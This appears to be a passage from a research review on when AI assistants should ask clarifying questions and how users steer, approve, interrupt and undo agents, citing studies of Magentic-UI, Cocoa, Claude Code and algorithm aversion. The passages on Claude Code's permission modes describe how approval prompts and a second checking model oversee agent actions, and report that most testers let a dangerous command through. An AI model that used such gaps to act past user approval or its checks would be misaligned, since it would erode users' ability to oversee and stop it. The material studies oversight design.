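The simplest remedy, telling the agent to ask, did not improve results when Li and colleagues tested it. They required GPT-6 Astra to ask the user at least one question before acting. The share of runs with a question rose from 38% to 100%, but the average share of requirements met went from 0.434 to 0.421, a difference small enough to be chance. On action tasks where the instruction was already complete, it fell from 0.583 to 0.472. The simulated users caused part of this drop by inventing new constraints when questioned, which real people might do less.

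Even perfect questions from the agent would have improved the results only to a limited extent. Of the runs that scored worse than the same task with its full original instruction, only 17.1% lost points solely because the user had left something out. In 59.9%, the agent worked on what the user asked for but got it wrong.

Telling a model to ask "when needed" works somewhat better than having it ask a fixed number of questions, but not reliably. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared this method, among others, with a modern version of Horvitz's rule. In that version, the model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability. It then simulates the answers to a possible question and asks it only if they would improve its decision enough to outweigh the burden of asking. The tests included guessing an animal, worth 1 point, and diagnosing a disease,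 worth 10.

The rule matched or beat the best alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. A rival method, which asked whenever the model's confidence fell below a fixed threshold, could do nearly as well, but only after the researchers had searched for the right threshold for each task and each penalty for asking. In one series of tests, the best threshold fell from 0.9 to 0.5 as the penalty rose, as Horvitz's rule implies. The rule did worse when the penalty was highest, scoring −0.96 points, whereas an agent that never asked would have scored 0.

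Training can improve on prompting because it can change a habit from earlier training. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) points out that developers train language models mainly to answer questions, and much less to decide when to ask one. Trinh and colleagues add that standard tests give a lucky guess the same score as a careful question.

To counter this, they trained Qwen3 32B, a fairly small open model, on 120 of their tasks. It earned 0.3 points for each question aimed at a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and got a final reward based on the share of gaps it had found. On tasks it had not seen, it asked better questions and passed more often. A model trained only on database tasks also improved at programming tasks, and vice versa, so it had learned something more general than a list of typical gaps. The 0.1 penalty represents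 the burden of asking, which Horvitz also counted, but the reward doesn't account for harm. A question gains points on average if it has more than a one-in-four chance of hitting a gap, whether a wrong guess would spoil a draft or delete a database.

Two other training studies show that a model that asks often does not necessarily ask well. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that prompted models either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to recover what was missing. They then trained a small model, rewarding it for asking only when a query was ambiguous and for asking questions whose answers made the correct result more likely. It beat larger models on three tests. *CLEAT* (2026) reports a trained agent that asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and judged correctly whether to ask in 84% of all cases, including those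 where the instructions were clear. Other methods asked about as often but were much less accurate in judging whether to ask.

### Where the rule breaks down

Horvitz's rule depends on an accurate estimate of p. Suppose an assistant is right only 90% of the time when it reports 99% confidence that the manager wants the email sent. It will send the email, for an expected value of 30 points, when asking would have been worth 80. Mistakes in p do the most harm when the stakes are high, because the assistant then has to tell 97% from 99%. Dong and colleagues found that their models' probabilities were reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much.

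The estimate p covers only the possibilities the assistant considers. LookOut had to estimate only whether the user wanted the calendar, but an assistant writing a board report can misunderstand the request in many ways, and it may not consider them all. If its files don't mention the warehouse fire, it may be 95% sure that pricing caused the weak March results, and so not ask the user.

Exploring first can help an assistant notice what information it is missing. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the description of the database tasks but no access to the databases, the share of gaps it asked about fell from 61% to 11%. So an agent that asks all its questions at the start will miss most of what it needs to know, although answers about the goal are most useful then. The best compromise is probably to read the files first, which does no harm, and then ask before doing any work that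 depends on a guess.

The harms weighed in the rule also vary from person to person. Horvitz noted that an unwanted interruption does more harm when someone is deep in another task, and that waiting does more harm when they are in a hurry. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. A threshold that suits beginners will therefore annoy many experienced users.

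A question also takes more effort and achieves less if the user can't answer it, as when an assistant asks the online shop's owner about payment software. In *Don't Guess, Just Ask*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) simulated 341 software projects and found that clarification improved both the written requirements and the code. Conversations with expert users were short and efficient, while those with vague users were long and yielded little. Horvitz dealt with such differences by letting users set the values or thresholds themselves, which works only if they know what they want and bother to change the settings.

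Finally, the rule doesn't account for earlier questions, though the tenth interruption of a morning is worse than the first. Dong and colleagues apply the same penalty to every question and acknowledge that this is a simplification. In the shared-folder example, at p = 0.80, asking is worth 70 points and acting 68. If each question lowers the value of asking the next one by a point, the assistant should stop asking by the fourth. Asking also loses its advantage if the user starts to miss one unwanted change in five, and people who see many approval prompts do tend to stop reading them.

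An assistant can interrupt users less by saving its questions for actions they cannot undo. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8% of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible. Nearly half of all the actions were in software engineering, where undoing things is unusually easy, so the share may be higher for an assistant that mainly sends emails.

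## How users guide and correct the assistant in practice

Users can guide an assistant by answering its questions, wording the request more carefully, editing the plan, turning down a suggestion, refusing an action, interrupting, doing a step themselves or undoing what the assistant has done. Magentic-UI, a research prototype from Microsoft, offers most of these controls and shows the agent's messages next to the browser it is working in. In *Magentic-UI*, Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues (2025) report watching 12 people use the prototype for an hour each while it ordered a pizza, collected tuna recipes and compared aquarium ticket prices at the same time. The study is too small to show how common a problem is, but the participants' comments help explain what goes wrong.

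### Requests and plans

A Magentic-UI user starts by typing a request. A lead program, which directs several specialised agents, asks a question if something seems unclear and then drafts a plan. This process fails when the user leaves something out and the program doesn't ask about it. One participant found that the agent had assumed they lived outside Washington state when it looked up aquarium prices. Five of the 12 participants wanted more questions when a task was vague.

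The user can catch such misunderstandings in the plan before the work starts. The plan is a list of steps in ordinary language, such as searching for recent papers and putting them in a spreadsheet. The user can rewrite the steps or type a comment, and the program updates the plan and shows it again. The agents do not begin until the user accepts it. Users can also save a plan that worked and run it again, as the sales manager might do every quarter.

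Seven participants edited plans to add their own preferences, but three complained that the system had ignored their changes. Five found the plans too wordy or thought that single steps combined too many things. One approved plans rather freely because they did not yet know what the system could do. Participants also said they wanted to be able to change the plan during the work, because nobody can foresee every choice a task will involve.

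Feng, Pu and colleagues (2024) built *Cocoa* around that idea for scientists, who often find out what they are looking for as they go. The scientist highlights a question in a document, and the agent proposes several plans. Each step in the chosen plan has a switch that assigns it to the agent or the scientist. The agent can run straight through its own steps or stop after each one, but it always pauses at the scientist's steps. If the scientist deletes an irrelevant paper from a list of search results, the agent uses the corrected list in the next step. If the scientist changes a step so much that the later ones no longer make sense, Cocoa replaces them.

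Sixteen researchers tried Cocoa and an ordinary chat window that used the same agent. They edited 28 of the 86 steps they completed in Cocoa, or about a third, and reassigned 15. Their median rating for ease of steering was 4 out of 5 for Cocoa and 3 for the chat, and nobody rated Cocoa lower. They found the two about equally easy to use and equally useful, so better steering did not lead them to rate the results more highly. Because the chat had no editable plan, the experiment doesn't show whether the plan, the switches or the editable results made the difference.

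In the lab, most participants gave every step to the agent, some out of curiosity and one for lack of time. Seven of them then used Cocoa for a week in their own research and kept more steps for themselves, such as developing arguments, reading papers closely and making strategic decisions. One often kept the last step because it concerned the project's main new idea, which they did not trust the agent to handle. Short experiments may therefore underestimate how much work people would keep, although evidence from seven volunteers is weak. Some participants also disliked losing the steps that Cocoa replaced, because the results of those steps could still have been useful.

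Plans are now common in commercial agents too. Anthropic's Claude Code has a plan mode in which it reads files and proposes changes but usually cannot edit the program until the user approves the plan. The user can edit the plan in a text editor, send it back with comments, or approve it and choose whether to review each edit. Anthropic warns in its documentation that the keyboard shortcut for leaving plan mode approves the plan if the approval question is on the screen. A user who means to back out can approve the plan by accident.

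### Suggestions and approval prompts

Inline code completion, the original form of GitHub Copilot, gives programmers control in much smaller steps. A suggestion appears in grey after the cursor, and the programmer presses a key to accept it or keeps typing to dismiss it. Accepted text becomes part of the context for the next suggestion. This method works well for a single line, which a programmer can read at a glance. A suggestion of 30 lines takes longer to check, and if the programmer accepts a mistake, later suggestions may build on it. Ignoring a suggestion also doesn't tell the program what was wrong with it.

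Agents produce too many changes for it to be practical for programmers to review each one before it is made. Claude Code can instead edit files freely and let the programmer review the changes afterwards. The programmer can still accept or reject them, but by then the agent has built further work on them.

Approval prompts cover actions that affect more than a draft. Magentic-UI's developers classified each type of action as never, always or possibly irreversible. Scrolling a page is never irreversible, so the agent does it without asking. The user must approve every file upload, because uploads are always irreversible. Clicking a button is possibly irreversible, so a language model decides in each case whether to ask.

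Participants wanted to be asked for approval before payments, emails and subscriptions. Half thought approval was unnecessary for adding an item to a shopping cart. Three were annoyed at having to approve a change of plan they had just requested. Four wanted a third choice besides yes and no, to explain what the agent should do instead.

Claude Code lets users choose how much to approve. These are its main settings:

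| Mode | What the agent does without asking | What the user does |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Little beyond reading files | Approves most edits, commands and network access |
| Accept edits | Edits, moves and deletes files in the project folder | Reviews the changes afterwards and approves most other commands |
| Plan | Explores the project and writes a plan | Edits, rejects or approves the plan |
| Auto | Most actions, with a second AI model checking for dangerous ones | Steps in when needed and answers a few remaining prompts |
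| Bypass permissions | Nearly everything, with no second model | Steps in when needed |

Claude Code's default mode used to be manual. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) calls that a safe choice but notes that it kept users from starting a large task and walking away. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on most of its plans, and it has since extended this to the others.

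Anthropic supported the change with an experiment, which the programmer Simon Willison describes in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company recruited 1,053 paid testers and replaced one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while auto mode would have blocked 89% of the commands. Paid testers may be less careful than people working on their own files, but that is unlikely to explain all of such a large gap.

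The second model does only part of what a user could do with a prompt. It blocks actions that go beyond the request, involve unfamiliar systems or seem to result from malicious instructions the agent has read. It can stop the agent from deleting a database, but it can't detect that the sales manager would rather not blame a supplier in front of the board. According to Anthropic, auto mode also encourages the agent to keep working without asking clarifying questions. Users who choose it to avoid approving commands may therefore be asked less often about choices they would have liked to make.

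Cursor, another coding tool, uses a similar system. Its second model blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Only about 7% of chats in this mode interrupt the user at least once.

### Interrupting, taking over and undoing

With fewer prompts, users have to notice problems themselves. Magentic-UI lets them pause the agent at any time and type a correction. They can also take control immediately by clicking in its browser. When they finish, they tell the agent what they changed and it continues.

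Participants took over to correct mistakes, to get past slow steps and to make choices that were easier to make than to explain. Some wanted to type in passwords themselves, while others wanted the agent to have them already. Two participants could not get past a CAPTCHA even when they took over and tried it by hand. One of them also complained that the agent kept to its original approach after the participant had added an option.

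Interrupting also requires attention. One participant said that watching the agent the whole time "defeats the whole purpose", and several wanted to do something else while it worked. A red dot showed when a task needed their input, but it could not alert them to a mistake the agent had not detected. Two participants found it hard to work out what had happened while they were away.

The agent can also hand a step to the user. Mozannar and colleagues told it to do this only when it needed clarification or the other agents had failed. They tested it on 162 difficult questions, with a language model that had access to human-written solution steps playing the user. Accuracy rose from 30.3% to 51.9%, although the agent asked for help in only 10% of the tasks. In 18% of them, the simulated user supplied the final answer because the agent had none. The result shows how much an agent can gain from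 a user who knows how to solve the problem, but many users don't know how.

Undoing was the weakest form of control in Magentic-UI. Four participants wanted to go back to a finished step, change it and run the task again from there, especially if they had not been watching when the mistake happened. Cocoa lets a scientist change an early search and have the agent repeat the later steps with the new results. One participant preferred to check each step before going on because rerunning the later ones wasted computing resources.

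Cocoa's steps are also unusually easy to repeat, since most involve searching for papers and summarising them. Rerunning a step can replace a bad summary, but it can't undo a pizza order or an email to the board. Similarly, restoring an earlier version of the manager's report would change only the file. If her team had already used the wrong figures, she would still have to find out who had seen them.

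### How much control people say they want

In 2019, before chatbots became common, Lubars and Tan surveyed people about how much they wanted to hand over to AI in *Ask not what AI can do, but what AI should do*. They collected about 1,000 responses covering 100 tasks. Each respondent considered one task and chose between no AI, a human leading with help from AI, an AI leading with help from a human, and full automation. The most popular choice was for the human to lead with help from AI. None of the tasks had an average preference for full automation.

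That result is less sweeping than it sounds because most tasks had only five answers in each version of the survey, and at least three of the five people had to choose full automation for the average to count as a preference for it. People also disagreed strongly about some tasks, including cleaning the house and breaking up with a partner. Their preferences depended most on whether they trusted the AI to do the task reliably and to act in their interests, so they may want to hand over more as AI improves.

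In their 2025 survey, Shao and colleagues asked 1,500 US workers about human involvement in tasks from their own jobs. An equal partnership with AI, level H3 on the Human Agency Scale, was the most common answer in 47 of 104 occupations. Editors were the only group who mostly chose H5, continuous human involvement. The researchers also asked AI experts how much involvement each task needed. Workers chose a higher level than the experts for 47.5% of tasks, the same level for 26.9%, and a lower level for the rest.

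The same workers favoured full automation for 46.1% of the tasks, assuming an AI could do them completely. Their most common reason was to free up time for more valuable work. In the arts, design and media, the figure was only 17.1%, and one person who was happy to use AI for tedious parts of the job added, "No content creation." People can thus want to automate some of their tasks but not others, a difference that is lost in a single average of how much control workers want.

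The gap between workers and experts is also hard to interpret. They were asked how much collaboration a task would need, so some of the gap may reflect different beliefs about what AI can do. Both groups answered in the first half of 2025, and AI can now do much more.

### What people do in chats

In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied what users do rather than what they want. They analysed 249,834 conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model labelled the conversations and the researchers saw only grouped results.

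The model classified 72% of the conversations as human-led with help from AI (H4) and 18.2% as H1 or H2, where people leave most of the work to the AI. H1 and H2 together accounted for 58.7% of conversations about making presentations and 53.3% of those about converting documents to another format, but only 4.9% of those about personal medical guidance. Nearly every type of task included conversations at all levels, so people doing similar tasks differed in how much they handed over.

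The 72% probably overstates how often users deliberately took charge. H4 means only that the AI needs human input to complete the task. Someone who describes a rash and answers three questions about it fits that definition, even if they accept everything the chatbot tells them.

Other labels describe more directly what users did with the output. Users accepted it without changes in 21% of conversations about trivial tasks (private and easy to reverse) and in 13% of those about high-stakes tasks, such as contracts with legal liability. Some may have edited the text after leaving the chat, so the true figures could be lower. Conversations also became longer as the stakes rose, from an average of 6.5 turns to 12.4.

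The trend is less reassuring for high-stakes tasks. The share of users who substantially adapted the output rose from 46% for trivial tasks to 60% for consequential ones, then fell to 52% for high-stakes ones. The share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% for consequential tasks to 21% for high-stakes ones. Shao and colleagues describe this as closer scrutiny in one place, but later warn that people may be weakening their oversight where it matters most. Both could be true. It makes sense for someone with a contract they can't assess to ask what it means before changing it, but an explanation from the same chatbot is not an independent check.

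Most users began with rather vague requests. The most common score was 2 on a scale from 1 (vague goals) to 6 (precise instructions with criteria for success). Users asked for the whole result at once in 41% of conversations. High-stakes requests were about a fifth more specific than trivial ones. People made up for vague first requests partly by having longer conversations.

This may be why the model found friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, in 49.7% of conversations. It attributed 19.4% of these cases to the user and 38.6% to the AI. In the other 42.0%, both made the problem worse, typically because the user left something out and the AI guessed wrong.

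Users tried to fix the problem in 78.7% of the conversations with friction. About half corrected the misunderstanding directly or supplied what was missing, and 22.3% reworded the request. Less than 1% started over in the same chat, although the study's data don't show whether people opened a new one.

| What the user did | Conversations in which the friction led to progress |
|---|---|
| Challenged the AI's reasoning | 81.5% |
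| Asked for a simpler output | 80.3% |
| Corrected a factual error | 76.8% |
| Asked questions to find the misunderstanding | 67.1% |
| Repaired the misunderstanding (all methods) | 61.8% |

Rewording the same request worked less well, and 19.8% of conversations in which users did only this ended unproductively. New information plausibly helps more than new wording, but these figures do not prove that a different strategy would have saved a failed conversation. People can correct a factual error only if they recognise it, and those who do probably know more about the subject. If the chatbot can't open a file, arguing with it won't help. The model may also have counted a chatbot giving in to a mistaken user as progress.

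The study doesn't show whether people who keep more control feel better about AI. Of the 17,004 conversations in which users discussed AI's effect on work, the model rated 63% as optimistic and about 2% as pessimistic. Shao and colleagues do not break these ratings down by level of agency. The ratings also concern jobs and careers, and a person can be optimistic about those but annoyed with the chatbot.

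All these numbers depend on how well the model applied the labels. The researchers compared its labels with their own on ten public conversations for each label, and at first it was right 56% of the time. They then revised the instructions until it got all ten right for every label. Because they used the same examples to make the revisions, this result is weak evidence of the model's accuracy on a quarter of a million other conversations, which the researchers could not read to check. The data also come from one company's consumer chat service and exclude its agent products. Agents can act without waiting for the user, while a chat answer usually has no effect until the user copies it somewhere.

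### What changes when the assistant is an agent

Programmers who use agents keep control of the goals and leave most of the details to the agent. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. A model listed the decisions in each session and labeled who made each one. On average, users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. Each user message led to about ten actions by the agent.

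Users who knew more about the task delegated more work at a time. A message from a novice led to about five actions, and one from an expert led to about 12. This remained true when Anthropic compared tasks of similar type and value. The model rated expertise partly by how precisely people gave directions, so the result may mostly show that clear instructions let an agent work for longer. Even so, it suggests that people who delegate a lot are not necessarily careless.

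In Anthropic's study of agent autonomy, experienced users were about twice as likely as new ones to let Claude Code run without approving individual actions, but they also interrupted it more. A turn is the agent's work from a user's message until it stops. People with around ten sessions interrupted in 5% of turns, and more experienced users in about 9%. Anthropic concludes that people continue to oversee the agent as they gain experience, but by watching and stepping in rather than approving each action.

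The figures fit that account, but they also fit less favorable ones. New users who approve every action can stop the agent at a prompt, so they have less need to interrupt it. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, where more goes wrong. The study also compares people with different amounts of experience, and those who found the agent unreliable may have quit before reaching hundreds of sessions. Manual approval was still the default at the time, so some of the change may come from people finding the setting they had wanted from the start.

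Users also interrupt for reasons other than oversight. In 32% of cases they supplied missing technical information or corrected something, but in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% they already had enough help to continue alone. Among Anthropic's staff, interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. A low interruption rate can therefore mean either that the agent is working well or that nobody is watching it.

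### Approving every step or stepping in when needed

An agent that takes ten actions per turn takes 1,000 actions over 100 turns. In manual mode, the user might have to approve several hundred of them. An experienced user who lets the agent run interrupts about nine times. If those nine interruptions catch the mistakes that matter, interrupting is a much better use of the user's attention than approving actions one by one. Anthropic's data show how often people interrupted, but not which mistakes they missed in the other 91 turns.

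The case against asking people to approve every action is fairly strong. The prompts gave testers a formal right to refuse but very little protection, since 86% of them let a clearly dangerous command through. Anthropic argues on similar grounds that regulators should not require such approval. The company sells the agent and benefits if people use it with fewer pauses, but Willison, who is sceptical about its security claims, agrees that constant approval does not make people safe.

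But users can only step in if they are watching, understand what is happening and have time to stop it. On the ten-level scale of automation, the change is roughly from level 5 to level 7, where the computer acts first and informs the user afterwards. That hardly matters for a draft, which the manager can restore later, but with an email to the board she loses the only control that would have worked, which is approving it before it is sent.

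Anthropic acknowledges that programmers are also unusually well placed to work this way, because they can test software before they release it. The owner of the online shop, who cannot program, can step in only if the mistake shows up in something they can judge, such as a wrong price on the website. People may also be less involved when tasks are hard to follow. When agents built by other companies on Anthropic's models worked on the simplest tasks, 87% of their actions appeared to have some human involvement, compared with 67% for complex tasks. Both figures are upper limits, because the model that labelled the actions sometimes recorded human involvement where there was none.

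Users therefore make better use of their control by intervening instead of approving each action when they can follow the work and reverse it, but they lose control when an action is final. Designers can combine both methods in one task. Participants in the Magentic-UI study wanted the agent to work in the background but still wanted to approve payments and emails, which is close to applying Horvitz's rule for when to ask.

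Users can also set limits before the work starts. Magentic-UI lets them list the websites an agent may visit without asking, and Claude Code lets them block particular tools, even in the mode that skips permission checks. Willison favours going further by running agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Similarly, Maes's Kasbah agents haggled freely but could not sell below $9. These limits reduce what an agent can do for the user, but they still apply when the user has stopped watching.

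## Whether the power to correct makes people more satisfied

The best-known experiments on correcting a machine's output used statistical models much simpler than an AI co-pilot. The model predicts a number, such as next month's sales, and a person decides whether to use the prediction. Such models usually predict better than people, but many people refuse to use one after seeing it make mistakes, even if they have seen a person make bigger ones. Researchers call this reluctance algorithm aversion. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) tested whether people would accept an imperfect model if they could correct its predictions.

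### Choosing a model that can be corrected

In the first experiment, 288 people in a university laboratory estimated how 20 real high-school students had done on a maths test. The estimates were percentiles, so a student at the 70th percentile had done better than 70% of those who took the test. Participants saw nine pieces of information about each student and could earn up to $5 for accuracy. They could also use a statistical model that had the same information. The researchers told them that the model was off by 17.5 percentile points on average.

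Most participants had to decide before they started whether to rely on the model or on their own judgement for all 20 students. Only 32% of those who could not change the model's estimates chose the model, compared with 76% of those who could change each estimate by up to 10 points and 73% of those who could overrule ten of the 20 estimates. Another group did not have to make this choice, because its members could see the model's estimates and use them however they liked.

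Other experiments produced similar results. In one, from an earlier working paper by Dietvorst and colleagues, people online ranked US states by number of airline passengers. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) registered their plan in advance and repeated the test with hourly bicycle rentals. The table shows how many people chose the model.

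| Task | People in the experiment | Chose a model they could not change | Chose a model they could change within limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students' test results, in a laboratory | 288 | 32% | 76% (up to 10 points each), 73% (any change to 10 of the 20) |
| States' airline passengers, online | 1,040 | 47% | 75% (up to 5 ranks each), 77% (any change to 10 of the 20) |
| Students' test results, online | 816 | 47% | 71% (up to 10 points), 71% (up to 5), 68% (up to 2) |
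| Bicycle rentals, online | 280 | 51% | 74% (up to 50 bicycles) |

In the third of these experiments, people were about as willing to use the model when they could change its estimates by two points as when they could change them by ten. With about 200 people in each group, the researchers could have missed a difference of several percentage points, but not a large one. Participants who chose the model also changed its estimates by much less than they were allowed to, averaging 5.0 points under the ten-point limit and 1.3 under the two-point limit. Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people wanted some control over the outcome but did not particularly want more of it. They tested only limits between two and ten points, so a one-point limit might have made people less willing to use the model.

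The result for the two-point limit is striking because changes that small could hardly earn anyone more money. The bonus was 20 cents for an average error between 15 and 20 points. If the model was off by its usual 17.5 points, someone who moved every estimate two points in the right direction would still be off by at least 15.5 and earn the same 20 cents. But few participants probably worked this out. Someone who expects to spot an occasional mistake has a reason to prefer a model she can correct, even if she does not care about feeling in charge. The choice alone therefore does not show whether participants wanted control or hoped to do better.

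People also prefer adjustable estimates when the estimates come from a person. In another experiment, with 2,014 people, some participants could use the estimates of an ordinary person who had done the task before. The option to adjust those estimates by up to five points raised the share who chose them from 21% to 41%. When the estimates came from an algorithm, the same option raised the share from 46% to 69%. People seem to dislike committing themselves to any source they know will sometimes be wrong. Co-pilot users rarely have to, because they can usually reject one draft and accept the next.

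### Satisfaction with the process

People may choose to use a model without enjoying it, so Dietvorst and colleagues also measured satisfaction in an online experiment with 818 people. For the first ten students, the researchers assigned half the participants to use the model's estimates unchanged, let a quarter adjust each estimate by up to 10 points, and let the remaining quarter change the estimates as much as they liked. Participants then rated their satisfaction with the process on a five-point scale, before learning how accurate they had been.

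People who could make changes were clearly more satisfied. The paper's test statistics imply a gap of 0.5 to 0.6 standard deviations. If the ratings roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 65% chance that a randomly chosen person who could make changes would be more satisfied than one who could not. People with the ten-point limit were about as satisfied as those with no limit.

However, the people who could make changes were only 0.11 to 0.14 standard deviations more confident that their process had worked well, a gap small enough to be chance. They were also no more accurate. The people who used the model unchanged made clearly smaller errors than those with no limit, and slightly smaller errors than those with the ten-point limit, though that second difference could be chance. So greater accuracy cannot explain the extra satisfaction. Similarly, the sales manager might enjoy revising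 her assistant's draft without thinking she had improved the report.

Part of the gap in satisfaction may come from having something to do, because people who could not change the model's estimates only looked at the estimate for each student and made none of their own. To rule this out, the researchers would have needed a group that did equally absorbing work with no effect on the bonus. In the laboratory experiment, people who chose the unchangeable model did enter their own estimates, which did not count, but the researchers did not compare satisfaction there.

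The same weakness makes the experiment a poor test of full automation. An important attraction of full automation is that the user can do something else while the system works. Someone who has to look at ten estimates she cannot change gets neither control nor free time, so she may be less satisfied than someone who hands over the whole task and leaves.

### What happens after people learn of the errors

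Control can keep people satisfied over time only if its effect lasts after they discover that the system makes mistakes. The working paper reports that the effect did last. After participants learned how far off their first ten estimates had been, only those who had used the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied with their process.

The journal article leaves this result out because the second rating differed from the first in more than one way. By then, participants had learned their scores and had also read about two other ways of working, which they were rating at the same time. Someone who had only looked at the model's estimates now knew that she might have been allowed to adjust them. Her satisfaction could have fallen because of the model's errors or because she had seen a more attractive option, and the experiment can't distinguish between the two. The evidence that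 control makes people more forgiving of errors is therefore much weaker than the evidence that it makes them more satisfied before they learn their scores.

Participants then chose how to make estimates for ten more students, and more than half in every group chose to combine the model's estimates with their own judgement. People who had been able to make changes in the first round were more willing to give up control in the second. About 30% of them chose to use the model unchanged, compared with 12% of those who had been required to use it that way in the first round. Those who had been able to make changes also thought better of the model relative to themselves.

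Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that satisfaction with the process may improve people's opinion of the model. They also mention a simpler explanation, that people who had made changes received feedback on their own performance, while those who had only looked at the estimates did not find out how hard the task was. If so, a period of control can teach people when they do not need control. The experienced Claude Code users who stopped approving every action may have learned something similar, although Anthropic's data do not show why they stopped.

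### Control compared with explanation

Bohlen and colleagues compared letting people change a model's output with showing them how the model works. Their model predicted bicycle rentals from the weather, the time of day and the type of day, and was off by about 80 bicycles on average. Some participants saw charts of how each factor affected the prediction. Separately, the researchers varied whether participants could change the predictions.

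The charts made little difference to people's choices. Of those who saw them, 64% chose the model, compared with 60% of those who did not. The experiment was too small to rule out a modest benefit, and Bohlen and colleagues calculate that they would have needed about 1,300 people to detect an effect on accuracy of the size they observed. They also did not check whether participants had studied the charts. Even so, the option to change predictions had a much larger effect on people's choices and required less effort. The experiment did not measure satisfaction.

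People can also control how a system works before it produces anything. For example, the sales manager could choose which files her assistant may use, instead of correcting the draft it writes from them. Cheng and Chouldechova (2023), in a paper also called *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, call this process control and compare it with outcome control, which lets people decide how to use the predictions. Letting people choose the algorithm for training the model reduced their aversion to it, but letting them change the model's inputs did not. People with both process and outcome control were no more willing to use the model than people with only one.

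That last result agrees with the finding that a ten-point limit attracted no more people than a two-point one. A little control seems to have most of the effect, so designers cannot assume that each extra setting will make users happier. Cheng and Chouldechova only partly reproduced the earlier results on outcome control and warn that such experiments can be hard to reproduce.

Designers may also be able to reduce aversion to algorithms without offering control. In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoided algorithms partly because they assumed that algorithms cannot learn from mistakes. Pointing out that an algorithm can learn helped reduce this reluctance. This suggests that a co-pilot should carry corrections over to the next draft, so that users don't have to repeat themselves and can see that correcting it was worthwhile.

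All these models predicted numbers, which people could change in a second. Correcting a report takes longer, and the user has to find the mistake first. People who work with language-model co-pilots may also feel the loss of control more strongly. In *Do It For Me vs. Do It With Me* (2025), 13 of 20 participants felt a loss of control when a co-pilot automated whole spreadsheet tasks.

### When the automation often fails

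The crane experiment mentioned earlier comes closer to the choice co-pilot users face, because participants had to decide whether to try the automation again or finish the job by hand. *Automation Accuracy Is Good, but High Controllability May Be Better* (Roy et al., 2019) reports results from 750 people recruited online, who played a game in which both the automation's accuracy and the ease of changing its result mattered.

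When people could easily change the result, their satisfaction stayed the same even if the automation was very inaccurate. A designer might conclude that good controls can make up for a bad model. If an assistant's draft is poor but easy to fix, a manager still gets the report she wants and may not blame the assistant for its mistakes.

Participants also strongly preferred manual control to automation, even though it was much slower and even when the controls were very poor. People who do most of a task by hand have little reason to care how accurate the automation is. Participants' satisfaction may therefore have stayed steady because they could manage without the automation, rather than because they were happy to correct its mistakes. In the manager's case, that would mean writing the report herself and ignoring the assistant.

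The preference for manual control may also depend on the task. Players may not mind taking longer to move a crane in a game, because doing it can be fun, but people may be happier to let the automation handle a job that seldom is, such as formatting 40 tables. The experiment is good evidence that people will sometimes give up speed for control, but it can't show how often they would do so in an office.

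Comments from people who tried a medication assistant suggest that the option to correct can also make people more willing to use automation. In *Designing Automation Boundaries for Trustworthy Smart Medication Support* (2026), one participant wrote that the undo option "made me comfortable using automation". Another suggested automating simple daily tasks but having the user confirm any action that affects safety.

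### When correcting mistakes lowers trust

Correcting a system can also make people think worse of it. In *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust* (Honeycutt, Nourani and Ragan, 2026), people reviewed the work of a simulated program that found objects in photographs. Some only marked whether the program was right, while others corrected it by adjusting the boxes it had drawn around the objects.

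The people who adjusted the boxes thought the program was less accurate and trusted it less. Whether they believed the program was learning from their corrections made no significant difference. People in every group thought the program became less accurate over time, although its accuracy never changed.

Honeycutt and colleagues then ran two similar experiments with a program that identified the topic of a text. Participants could correct the list of words that the program treated as most relevant to the topic. This time, making corrections did not affect trust or perceived accuracy, and people in every group wrongly thought the program was improving.

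The researchers had expected the harm to be smaller in the second task because it is more subjective. In the first task, an object is either inside the box or not, so every adjustment reminds the user of a mistake. People can reasonably disagree about which words matter most in a paragraph, so a user who edits the list may feel she is adapting the program to her own view. The tasks also differed in other ways, for example one used images and the other text, so the experiments do not prove that subjectivity was the cause.

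This distinction may help explain why participants in the forecasting experiment came to think better of the model after adjusting it. They did not know a student's real result when they changed an estimate, so they did not see a clear error. Their changes also affected their own bonus, whereas the people who adjusted boxes were giving feedback to a program.

Co-pilot users both fix errors and adjust drafts to their preferences. If the manager has to fix three wrong sales figures, she may reasonably wonder what else is wrong, whereas making the same number of edits to suit her board's taste in tone may leave her trust intact. But Honeycutt and colleagues measured trust and perceived accuracy rather than satisfaction, and she could trust an assistant less while being glad she could correct it. Somewhat lower trust may be useful if it makes her read the next draft more carefully.

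Users are likely to be least happy when the system ignores their corrections. Honeycutt and colleagues cite research on human teams in which people trusted a decision more if the leader considered their input, but less if the leader ignored it. Some people who tried Magentic-UI also complained when the system disregarded their changes to its plan.

### Controls that do nothing

If people mainly want to feel in charge, a control might satisfy them even if it doesn't work. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in 2018 with a slider that supposedly adjusted how popular the posts in a Twitter feed were. For some participants, the slider only shuffled the posts, but they were about one point more satisfied on a seven-point scale than people with no slider. They also readily found explanations for posts that didn't match the setting.

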